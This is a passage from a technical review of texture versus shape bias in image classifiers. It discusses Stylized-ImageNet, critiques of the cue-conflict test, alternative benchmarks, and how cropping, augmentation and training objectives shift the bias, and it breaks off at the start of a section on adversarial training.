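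Iterative style transfer was too slow to stylize all of ImageNet. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, timed it at about 14 seconds per image on one graphics processor, at a width of 256 pixels. At that speed, ImageNet's 1.33 million images would take about seven months. Their method, AdaIN, needs less than 0.03 seconds per image, or about ten hours for the whole collection. AdaIN also differed from the algorithm used to make the cue-conflict images, so a network trained on SIN couldn't do well on those images just by adapting to the quirks of one method.

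AdaIN passes the photograph and the painting through the first few layers of VGG-19, a network already trained to classify images. Each layer produces maps of where certain patterns occur. For every map at the last of these layers, AdaIN calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over all positions. It then shifts and rescales the photograph's map so that both figures match the painting's. With the subscript c for the photograph and s for the painting, a value x in the photograph's map becomes

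$$x_{\text{new}}=\mu_s+\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_c}\,(x-\mu_c)$$

For example, a map that responds to coarse brushstrokes might have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for the photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 for the painting. A position with the value 3 becomes 5 + (3 / 1) × (3 − 2) = 8, and a position with the value 1 becomes 2. The brushstroke response is now much stronger on average, but it is still strongest in the same place. The method therefore changes the surface of a picture while roughly keeping its layout. A second network, the decoder, turns the altered maps back into an image.

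A coefficient α sets the strength of the effect. With f for the VGG-19 layers, g for the decoder, c for the photograph and t for the maps that AdaIN has altered, the output is

$$g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(c)+\alpha\,t\big)$$

At α = 0 the decoder approximately reproduces the photograph, and at α = 1 it applies the painting's style at full strength. Geirhos and colleagues used α = 1. They took their styles from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings, and stylized each photograph once.

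After this treatment, one photograph of a lemur may have thick oil strokes and another may look like a pencil study, so fur no longer identifies the animal. The method also replaces the photograph's colours with the painting's, unless the user takes an extra step to preserve the original colours. Colour is therefore a poor clue in SIN too, and any change in a network trained on SIN could come partly from the altered colours.

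### What changed after training on it

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and three BagNets on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) and compared them with the same architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet-50 | BagNet, 33 pixels | BagNet, 17 pixels | BagNet, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 92.9 | 86.4 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
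| ImageNet | SIN | 16.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| SIN | SIN | 79.0 | 48.9 | 29.3 | 10.0 |
| SIN | ImageNet | 82.6 | 53.0 | 32.6 | 10.9 |

A ResNet-50 trained on photographs reaches only 16.4% accuracy on the repainted images of Stylized-ImageNet. One trained on Stylized-ImageNet reaches 82.6% on photographs, and the researchers conclude that what it learned transfers very well to ImageNet.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the SIN-trained ResNet-50 had trained on both kinds of image and the other network on only one. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers started SIN training from networks already trained on ImageNet because this gave better results. That earlier training doesn't guarantee a good score on photographs. The 9-pixel BagNet had it too, and its score fell from 70.0% to 10.9% after SIN training. But a ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images might not reach 82.6%.

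The BagNets' results show that repainting removes much of the useful local information. With 9-pixel patches, a BagNet trained and tested on ImageNet reaches 70.0% accuracy, while one trained and tested on SIN reaches 10.0%. Some of the local information survives, though, as a BagNet with 33-pixel patches still gets 48.9% on SIN, where random guessing would get 0.5%. Larger structures therefore help a model classify SIN images but are not strictly necessary.

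Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so this is good evidence that the texture bias came from the training data.

Such a shift may not need many new features. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained a smaller ResNet on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and froze all its filters. They then trained it on repainted images, changing only the numbers that rescale and shift each feature map. On 400 cue-conflict images, its shape answers rose from 63 to 130. On the 100 of these whose texture also belonged to one of the 20 classes, its texture answers fell from 39 to 13. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary training produces shape features but the network gives them little weight.

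Chen and colleagues tested what each feature map in the SIN-trained ResNet-50 responds to by comparing its active regions with outlines that people had drawn around objects, parts, colours and textures in images. The SIN-trained network had more maps that matched colours and textures than the standard network did, and fewer that matched objects and their parts. A network can evidently classify images by shape without having more maps that detect whole objects.

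### Which network produced which improvement

Geirhos and colleagues claim in the title of their paper that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. Their evidence comes from three ResNet-50s. They trained the first on SIN alone and the second on SIN and ImageNet together. They made the third, Shape-ResNet, by training the second further on ImageNet alone, a step known as fine-tuning.

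Geirhos and colleagues reported a shape bias only for the network trained on SIN alone. The table combines their results with shape biases for the other two networks from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), which compared 48 differently trained ResNet-50s.

| Training | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
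| ImageNet | 21% | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| SIN | 81% | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 35% | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 20% | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The detection scores measure how well a system finds objects in photographs from the Pascal VOC 2007 collection and draws a box around each one. Each ResNet-50 supplied the image features for a detection system. Scores are out of 100, and a box is correct if it overlaps the true one enough.

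The network with a strong shape bias has none of the best scores. It is 16 points less accurate than the standard network on photographs, no better at detection and slightly worse on mCE. Shape-ResNet has the best accuracy and detection score, with about the same shape bias as the standard network. The jointly trained network has the best mCE and improved on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, but its shape bias is 35%, so it is still texture-biased by the usual definition.

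Chen and colleagues had already noticed that fine-tuning reversed the bias, and measured a texture bias of 79.7% afterwards, but it is not entirely clear which network they tested. They describe it as the SIN-trained network after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and their footnote identifies only the SIN-trained version among the files that Geirhos and colleagues released. Geirhos and colleagues, however, made Shape-ResNet by fine-tuning the jointly trained network. Chen and colleagues probably tested Shape-ResNet, because their result is equivalent to a shape bias of 20.3%, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports 20% for Shape-ResNet. Even if they tested a different network, that later measurement leaves little doubt that Shape-ResNet had lost its shape bias.

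Shape-ResNet also lost most of its ability to classify repainted images. On a test set of such images in 16 broad categories, the same comparison found 91.0% accuracy for the jointly trained network, 45.0% for Shape-ResNet and 37.1% for the standard one. The original claim could still be partly defended, because Shape-ResNet kept an eight-point advantage over the standard network. Shape bias measures how often a network classifies by shape rather than texture when the two conflict, so a network could have learned better shape features from SIN and still classify by texture in those cases. Better shape features might explain the higher detection score, since drawing a box around an object requires finding its edges. But this is a different claim from the one in the title, and the cue-conflict test can't confirm it.

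Extra training may also explain part of the gain in accuracy. Shape-ResNet started from a network already trained on ImageNet, then made 45 passes through the combined images and 60 more through ImageNet. The standard network had no such extra training, and its accuracy is only 0.6 points lower. Separating the effects would require training the standard network on photographs for the same additional number of passes.

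The case for robustness is stronger. The network trained on SIN alone has a top-1 error of about 40% on clean photographs, against 24% for the standard network, yet their mCEs are nearly equal, so its error must rise less when images are corrupted. It did clearly better than the standard network on the three kinds of noise in ImageNet-C and clearly worse on defocus blur. In tests on Geirhos and colleagues' own distorted images, it beat the standard network on almost everything except blur. They suggest that blur was a problem because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

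Training on repainted images helps with many corruptions, but the reason could be the variety of the images rather than the shift towards shape. Mummadi and colleagues tried to separate the two. They trained networks on edge maps (white-on-black outlines that an edge-detecting network extracts from photographs), on repainted photographs, and on several combinations. They then trained each network again on data that included ordinary photographs. These networks and one trained only on photographs all reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences on corrupted images can't come from differences in general ability. The shape bias in the table is calculated from their counts for 100 cue-conflict images.

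| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

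Mummadi and colleagues' network trained on edge maps gave more shape answers than their network trained on repainted photographs, 46 against 34, but its shape bias as Geirhos and colleagues define it was lower, 75% against 94%. Mummadi and colleagues say that edge maps produced a stronger shape bias, which fits the first measure but not the second. Their claim is also supported by a test in which they cut images into an 8 by 8 grid and shuffled the pieces. The network trained on edge maps classified 11% of these images correctly and the one trained on repainted photographs 18%, so the network trained on edge maps seems to depend more on the overall arrangement.

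The main conclusion doesn't depend on which measure is better. Training on edge maps more than tripled the shape bias but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Training on the blended images gave the highest accuracy and the lowest shape bias of the five altered sets. One weakness is that in the second round of training, edge maps, repainted or not, counted for only a hundredth as much as photographs, while repainted photographs counted fully. Altered images therefore had much less influence on the networks trained on edge maps at that stage, which may have made those networks less robust. But they kept a strong shape bias, and it didn't protect them against image corruption.

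Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting works as a strong form of data augmentation, with the higher shape bias as a by-product. When they took the styles from other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings, the networks became nearly as robust, so the benefit for noise, blur and the other corruptions doesn't depend on artistic styles. Artistic styles could still matter for renditions, because ImageNet-R contains actual paintings and a network trained on imitation paintings has already been trained on similar images.

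## Does the cue-conflict test show what a model relies on?

The cue-conflict test shows only which cue, texture or shape, determines a network's answer when the two disagree. Geirhos and colleagues took the results to show which cue each network relied on most. But the cues agree in ordinary photographs, and a network that follows texture when they conflict may still depend mainly on shape when they agree.

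### Preference and reliance

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a network's preference for a cue from its reliance on it. Preference is which cue determines the classification when cues conflict, and reliance is how much accuracy the network loses without a cue.

A network can rely on shape to recognise objects in photographs and still count as texture-biased on the cue-conflict test. Suppose a network adds up evidence and needs 4 points to recognise a cat. In a photograph, the cat's shape supplies 6 points and its fur supplies 2. The network still recognises the cat if we smooth away the fur, but fails if we scramble the shape, so it relies on shape. Style transfer might then cover the whole picture with elephant skin, filling four times the area that the fur took up. The skin would supply 8 points for "elephant" against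 the shape's 6 for "cat", and the network would count as texture-biased.

Removing cues can mislead too. If either cue is enough by itself, removing one won't lower accuracy, even if the network normally uses both. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) describe a related difficulty they call the latency problem. A network may have usable shape information that stronger cues overshadow, so a texture answer doesn't prove that the information is missing.

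Some researchers now distinguish between preferring shape and relying less on texture when they describe their results. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet partly to imitate a network that had learned from event-camera data. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they pick up edges well. The ResNet's shape bias moved towards the human level, but Kihara and colleagues call this a shift of preference rather than a strict reduction in reliance on texture. They also cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces. As the pieces got smaller, the ResNet lost accuracy faster than an ordinary one, so both kinds of test pointed towards shape in this case.

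### Problems with the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in cue-conflict images also carries colour and local shape. In one example, a boat with the texture of chairs, parts of the chairs' contours survive. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found statistical signs of the same mixing. They measured how accurately ImageNet-trained models recognised each class in the conflict images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. When models recognised a class's texture well, they also tended to recognise that class well in the silhouettes and edge drawings. This is only suggestive, because some classes may be easier to recognise in any form. Accuracy on the shape cue tracked accuracy on the edge drawings but not on the silhouettes, which suggests that the test measures local contours better than overall form.

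The texture also fills the background. ResNet-50 averages its final feature maps over the whole image, so evidence for the texture class comes from everywhere, while evidence for the shape class comes from only part of the image. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested the effect by covering the background with a white mask and increasing its opacity in steps.

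Tartaglini and colleagues also borrowed a procedure from research on how children learn words. Each trial had an anchor image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. They compared the numbers that a network computes for each image just before its class scores. They counted a shape decision if the anchor's numbers were closer to those of the shape match, so no trials went unused. With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50's shape bias was 2%, compared with 22% in the original experiment. With white backgrounds, it rose to slightly above 50%. An ImageNet-trained vision transformer, a network in which distant patches of an image can influence each other directly, reached between 70% and 80%.

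Only the images had changed, not the network. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 models on the masked images and found that scores rose substantially across the whole set. Masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on Stylized-ImageNet did.

The masking shows that the score depends heavily on how much of the picture the texture covers, but it doesn't establish 50% as the true figure for ResNet-50. A white background removes texture, but it also gives the object a crisp outline. In Tartaglini and colleagues' test, even untrained ResNet-50s had a strong shape bias, possibly because the anchor and the shape match overlapped pixel for pixel. When the researchers moved the objects to random positions, every model stayed above 50%, though by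 more varied margins.

Baker and colleagues had already used plain backgrounds. They filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19 gave the texture class a higher probability than the shape class in 23 of the 40 cases. The shape class got the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. In 31 cases, the network's top answer was neither the shape class nor the texture class. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the result by saying that the networks classified by texture when the cues conflicted. That summary fits the results for animals much better than those for man-made objects.

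Burgert and colleagues' remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. None of these studies repeated the preference test with written labels, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

Kim and colleagues found that people may also have chosen shape so often because the textures were hard to identify. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. People got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. Unclear textures may therefore partly explain both the human shape bias of 95.9% and the difficulty people had when Geirhos and colleagues told them to answer by texture.

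### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They used 800 images from ImageNet's validation set, 50 for each of the 16 categories in the original experiment. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which were about 75 pixels wide. They disrupted local shape the same way, using a 6 by 6 grid with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

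For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour. It smooths out the texture of surfaces such as fur or gravel but keeps strong edges.

Twenty people each saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose a category name from an alphabetical grid or clicked "not clear". The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

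| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with reduced texture but only 28% on images with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. But Geirhos and colleagues had attributed the bias to the training images and had not called it inherent.

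The choice of photographs probably made the network look less dependent on texture than it is. Burgert and colleagues picked the images that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. A network can lose some of the evidence in such images and still classify them correctly. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder, so the selection may not explain the whole drop from 80% to 62%. Disrupting local shape still lowered accuracy more than reducing texture did in 88% of the classes. Zebra, corn and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

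A bigger problem is that the two treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue survived, using local contrast and fine detail for texture and edge similarity for shape. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when about half the texture was removed, but the experiment doesn't show how much more it would lose without the rest. A stronger filter would not easily solve this, because Gaussian blur, which left only 35% of the texture, also removed a third of the shape.

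The scoring was also stricter for networks, whose answers counted as correct only if the right category had a probability above one half. When Burgert and colleagues took the most probable category instead, ResNet-50's score rose from 28% to 36% with disrupted local shape and from 80% to 84% with reduced texture. The gap between the two scores narrowed from 52 to 48 points, but their order stayed the same.

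The human results show the limits of measuring reliance on a cue by removing it. People did almost as well when the large pieces were shuffled or when the texture was reduced. This is more likely because what remained in each case was enough than because people use neither global shape nor texture.

### Where local shape ends and texture begins

This disagreement is partly about definitions. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of small parts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, as in their picture of many bottles. They claimed that networks use local textures instead of global shapes.

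Suppose a network recognises elephants by trunk tips, ear edges and toenails, wherever in the picture they appear. Cutting the image into small pieces would destroy many of those parts, so the network would seem to rely on local shape in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. But the network would also label a jumble of elephant parts an elephant, which is close to what Geirhos and colleagues meant by classifying by texture.

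The shuffling results count against an extreme version of the texture account, in which networks use only very fine detail. Most patches a few pixels wide would stay intact inside the 37-pixel pieces, yet ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. It seems to need larger structures, many of which stay intact in 75-pixel pieces. But the finer grid also creates more false edges where pieces meet, and these may cause some of the loss.

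Baker and colleagues separated local contours from global shape more directly. They took six black silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and rearranged their parts. This destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. The right class was still among VGG-19's top five predictions for five of the six. The exception was a shirt, for which it predicted "sweatshirt". People who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second correctly named only 23% of them.

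The researchers then kept the overall shapes but gave the silhouettes saw-toothed edges. People named 92% of these correctly, but VGG-19's top five answers never included the right class. Its answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, probably because the jagged edges resembled curly fur. Changing the contour therefore had much the same effect as changing the texture, and at this scale the two are hard to tell apart.

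Six pictures are too few to support the paper's claim that convolutional networks have no access to global shape. VGG-19 also gave the correct class a probability about 2.3 times higher when the silhouettes were whole, so rearranging them had some effect.

Another of the paper's comparisons is especially relevant to line drawings. VGG-19 had the right class in its top five for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only 3 when the same shapes were outlines and 7 when they were white silhouettes on a black background. The contours were the same each time, so the way a contour is drawn matters by itself.

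### Measuring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues object to the shape-bias score as well as the images. The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. They also object to limiting the network to a short list of answers, because this can turn a wrong answer into a right one. ImageNet-R's list of 200 classes can have the same effect.

Limiting the choices to a short list of classes hid some of the preference for texture. With the short list, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks averaged 20% accuracy for shape and 30% for texture, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%. With all 1,000 classes available, they averaged 4% and 21%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%.

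Each image in REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues' replacement, has only one cue, either shape or texture. Ten categories have distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberry and brain coral. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black. For the texture images, the researchers cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People agreed much more about these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures, compared with 0.29 for the cue-conflict textures. Part of the improvement is because the task is easier, with a single cue per image and categories chosen to be distinctive.

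The new score uses the rank r of the correct class among all of a model's answers. For N images, sensitivity to a cue is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct class comes first for one image, second for another and tenth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.53. Kim and colleagues calculate it separately for the shape images and the texture images. Shape preference is then

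$$P_{\text{shape}} = \frac{S_{\text{shape}}}{S_{\text{shape}}+S_{\text{texture}}}$$

Ranking ResNet-50s by shape sensitivity gives a very different order from ranking them by shape bias.

| ResNet-50 training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The same, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
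| Modern recipe with heavy augmentation | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Adversarial, one of the strongest settings | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias in the table but the lowest shape sensitivity, while the network trained with the modern recipe has the lowest shape bias and the highest shape sensitivity. The standard network is about equally sensitive to both cues. Shape-ResNet has about the same shape bias as the standard network, but its shape sensitivity is well above the standard network's, so it probably did learn better shape features from the repainted images.

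Kim and colleagues checked whether REFINED-BIAS would show a higher shape preference after training methods meant to encourage the use of shape, and no change after adversarial training. REFINED-BIAS gave this result, but the measures of Burgert and colleagues and of Tartaglini and colleagues did not. The argument is partly circular, since a benchmark is supposed to test whether those training methods work. BagNets provide a better check because they can't detect the global shape of a large object. Their shape sensitivity was between 0.05 and 0.24, and their texture sensitivity was at least 0.72.

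The results also depend on the categories. When Kim and colleagues used categories without distinctive shapes or textures, none of the methods meant to encourage shape had a significant effect. White lines on black are also unlike most photographs, and the modern recipe includes strong colour distortions, so its high shape sensitivity could partly reflect a tolerance for strange-looking images. The same problem led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer.

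### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues found a way to change an object's global arrangement without changing its parts. In a visual anagram, the same 16 square pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The researchers made these images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts how to make the picture look more like a wolf. The program then rearranges the picture's pieces, gets a second prediction for an elephant, moves that prediction back into the original order and combines the two predictions. The finished picture should look like a wolf in the original arrangement and an elephant in the other.

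The test has 72 pairs of images, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

$$CSS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

CSS stands for configural shape score, f is the model, x⁽¹⁾ and x⁽²⁾ are the two arrangements, and y⁽¹⁾ and y⁽²⁾ are the correct animals. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about one pair. A model that responded only to the pieces, regardless of their order, would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero.

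ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, or 12 of the 72 pairs. The three BagNets got between one and four pairs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, even though the two have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. One version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, scored 61.1%. The highest-scoring models approached the human level.

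Training on Stylized-ImageNet and adversarial training raised shape bias considerably but made little or no difference to this score. A network can therefore become much more shape-biased on the cue-conflict test without getting much better at recognising how an object's parts fit together.

Doshi and colleagues also examined the models' internal responses. In ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same pieces produced more similar responses than two pictures of the same animal, all the way to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model trained with text, the animal mattered more by the later layers. DINOv2's score dropped sharply when the researchers let patches in its middle layers draw only on nearby patches. Blocking the nearby patches instead had little effect. This is good evidence that DINOv2 combines information from distant parts of the picture.

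The comparison between ResNet-50 and the best models is less well controlled than the comparison between the two pictures in a pair. The researchers asked the diffusion model for paintings in black paint on a grey background, so the anagrams are renditions. Models trained on large collections of web images were probably trained on many more paintings than ResNet-50 was, which may explain some of their advantage.

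ResNet-50's 12 pairs also suggest that Baker and colleagues went too far in claiming that convolutional networks have no access to global shape. But features that form where two pieces meet could explain some of those successes. BagNets' low scores rule this out only for features up to 33 pixels wide, and the pieces are 64 pixels wide.

### What remains of the original claim

ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose the texture class much more often than people do on the original cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues found a 22% shape bias for ResNet-50, as Geirhos and colleagues had. But this figure measures a preference on those particular images and is a poor guide to how well a network recognises shape.

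Geirhos and colleagues' distinction between local and global information has held up better than their emphasis on texture. ResNet-50 uses the overall arrangement of an object's parts, but much less than people or the best recent models do. The local information it uses includes both the contours of small parts and surface patterns, and no experiment has yet cleanly measured how much it relies on each.

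## What makes a classifier favour texture or shape?

Training on repainted images made ResNet-50 classify mostly by shape instead of mostly by texture, so the network's design alone does not determine which it favours. The design could still have some influence, as could the training objective or the routine cropping and recolouring of the training photographs. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one of these factors and keep the rest fixed.

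### Can networks learn shape as easily as texture?

In *Exploring the Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann and Kornblith (2019) tested whether convolutional networks learn texture more easily than shape. They trained separate copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to classify either shape or texture, using images labelled for both.

They used three kinds of images. The first was the set of 1,200 cue-conflict images. The second was large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. The third came from ImageNet-C, with the object as the shape and the type of corruption as the texture.

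Both networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. On the cue-conflict images, both ended up substantially more accurate on shape, and AlexNet needed less training data to learn it. But the comparison favours shape, because the images were made from more pictures of each shape category than of each texture category. After Hermann and Kornblith set aside one picture from each category for testing, the networks had nine pictures of each shape to learn from and only two of each texture.

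The letters give a fairer comparison because both cues use the same alphabet, and AlexNet's accuracy still rose faster for shape than for texture. A BagNet limited to 17-pixel patches learned texture more easily, as expected if the large letters can't be recognised from small patches. Ordinary convolutional networks therefore seem able to learn shape readily when the labels require it, but ImageNet's labels often don't.

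### Shape information inside texture-biased networks

A network trained on ImageNet may also detect shape without using it much in its answers. To check, Hermann and Kornblith froze trained networks and fed the output of one layer at a time to a linear classifier, which learned to name either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

The classifier identified 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures using the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Using ResNet-50's final feature maps, it identified 66.2% of the shapes and 80.9% of the textures. Accuracy on shape fell in AlexNet's later layers and after ResNet-50 averaged each feature map. Averaging discards the position of each response, so it probably removes information about how the parts are arranged.

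A lot of shape information therefore reaches the last stages of both networks. The experiment doesn't show that the networks use it on photographs, because the linear classifier was trained separately on shape labels. It also doesn't show how much of the information is about global shape, since the contours of small parts may be enough to tell 16 categories apart.

### Architecture and training objective

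Hermann and Kornblith found that replacing every convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, made little difference to its shape bias. With the same training settings, the shape bias was 23.2% for the ordinary network and 20.2% for the attention version.

Among 16 other designs, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have a higher shape bias. The training settings were the same, but the designs differed in many ways, so the correlation doesn't show which feature matters. Comparisons between published convolutional networks and transformers are even weaker evidence, because their training settings usually differ too.

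ImageNet's labels could also lead classifiers to use texture, since telling apart more than a hundred dog breeds depends partly on fur. Hermann and Kornblith therefore tested networks that had learned their features without labels. They froze the features and trained only a new final classifier on ImageNet.

A network trained to tell whether a photograph was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. The difference came almost entirely from naming the texture less often. On cue-conflict images, the rotation-trained network named the texture 29.8% of the time, against 48.2% for the label-trained one, while the two named the shape at similar rates (14.2% and 13.5%).

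Another method, SimCLR, trains a network to produce similar representations of two altered copies of the same photograph. The resulting network had a shape bias of 37.0%. But SimCLR's alterations include strong colour changes and blur, and a network trained on ordinary labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%. The alterations therefore seem to have mattered more than the training objective.

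### Why cropping favours local cues

Standard ImageNet training cuts a random rectangle from each photograph and resizes it to fit the network's input. The rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph, and every share in that range is equally likely.

A square crop covering 8% of a square photograph is only 28% as wide as the photograph. If an elephant fills the frame, the crop might show an eye and some wrinkled skin, or just a patch of flank. The label is still "elephant", so training rewards any feature that can identify the animal from that fragment.

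If the elephant takes up only the middle 60% of the photograph's width and height, a square crop must cover at least 36% of the photograph to contain all of it. Many larger crops are still far enough off-centre to cut off a leg or the trunk. When the minimum crop is 8% of the photograph, about 47% of square crops contain the whole animal, averaged over all sizes and positions. If the minimum were 64%, every square crop would contain it.

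Hermann and Kornblith trained ResNet-50 with the minimum crop area raised in steps from 8% to 64% of the image. Shape bias went up and accuracy on photographs went down. They changed nothing else about the augmentation, so this is good evidence that small crops cause part of the texture bias. They also trained Inception-ResNet v2, a larger convolutional network, on central crops only. It gave more shape answers throughout training than a copy trained on random crops, but its best accuracy on photographs was 77.3%, compared with 80.3% for the copy.

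Small crops should favour local cues of any kind, including the shape of a tusk's tip and the texture of the skin around it. The rise in shape bias therefore doesn't show which of these cues the network had been using.

### Colour, noise and blur

Hermann and Kornblith then trained ResNet-50s on central crops and applied one further alteration to about half of the training images. The table gives the percentage of cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, its shape bias, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

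| Alteration | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 45.1% | 25.2% | 69.7% |
| Rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 11.3% | 47.9% | 19.1% | 70.7% |
| Cutout (masking part of the image) | 12.1% | 47.4% | 20.3% | 71.5% |
| Sobel filter (edges only) | 14.4% | 42.9% | 25.1% | 52.4% |
| Blur | 17.4% | 41.5% | 29.6% | 68.6% |
| Colour distortion | 19.9% | 39.9% | 33.3% | 69.9% |
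| Noise | 23.2% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 67.7% |

Noise had the largest effect. The drop in texture answers alone would have raised shape bias only to about 32%, so the network also got better at naming the shape. Colour distortion raised shape bias by eight points without lowering accuracy.

Rotation and cutout lowered shape bias, which fits the explanation for cropping. Both make an object's overall shape a less reliable clue. A rotated elephant has its legs in an unusual place and a masked one may have no head, but the visible skin looks much the same.

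The Sobel result is harder to explain. Edge-filtered images had no effect here, but Mummadi and colleagues more than tripled shape bias by training on edge maps. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree.

Hermann and Kornblith report that models with a stronger preference for shape did better than standard models on ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. They also found that this preference depends on training settings unrelated to the images. In ResNet-50s trained on 16 broad categories, a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment of the filters larger, produced more answers based on shape. Two networks can therefore have similar accuracy but quite different shape biases just because their training settings differ.

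### Adversarial training

Adversarial training raises shape bias more than any of these simple alterations. For every training image x with label y, the procedure looks for a small perturbation Δ that makes the loss L as large as possible, then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

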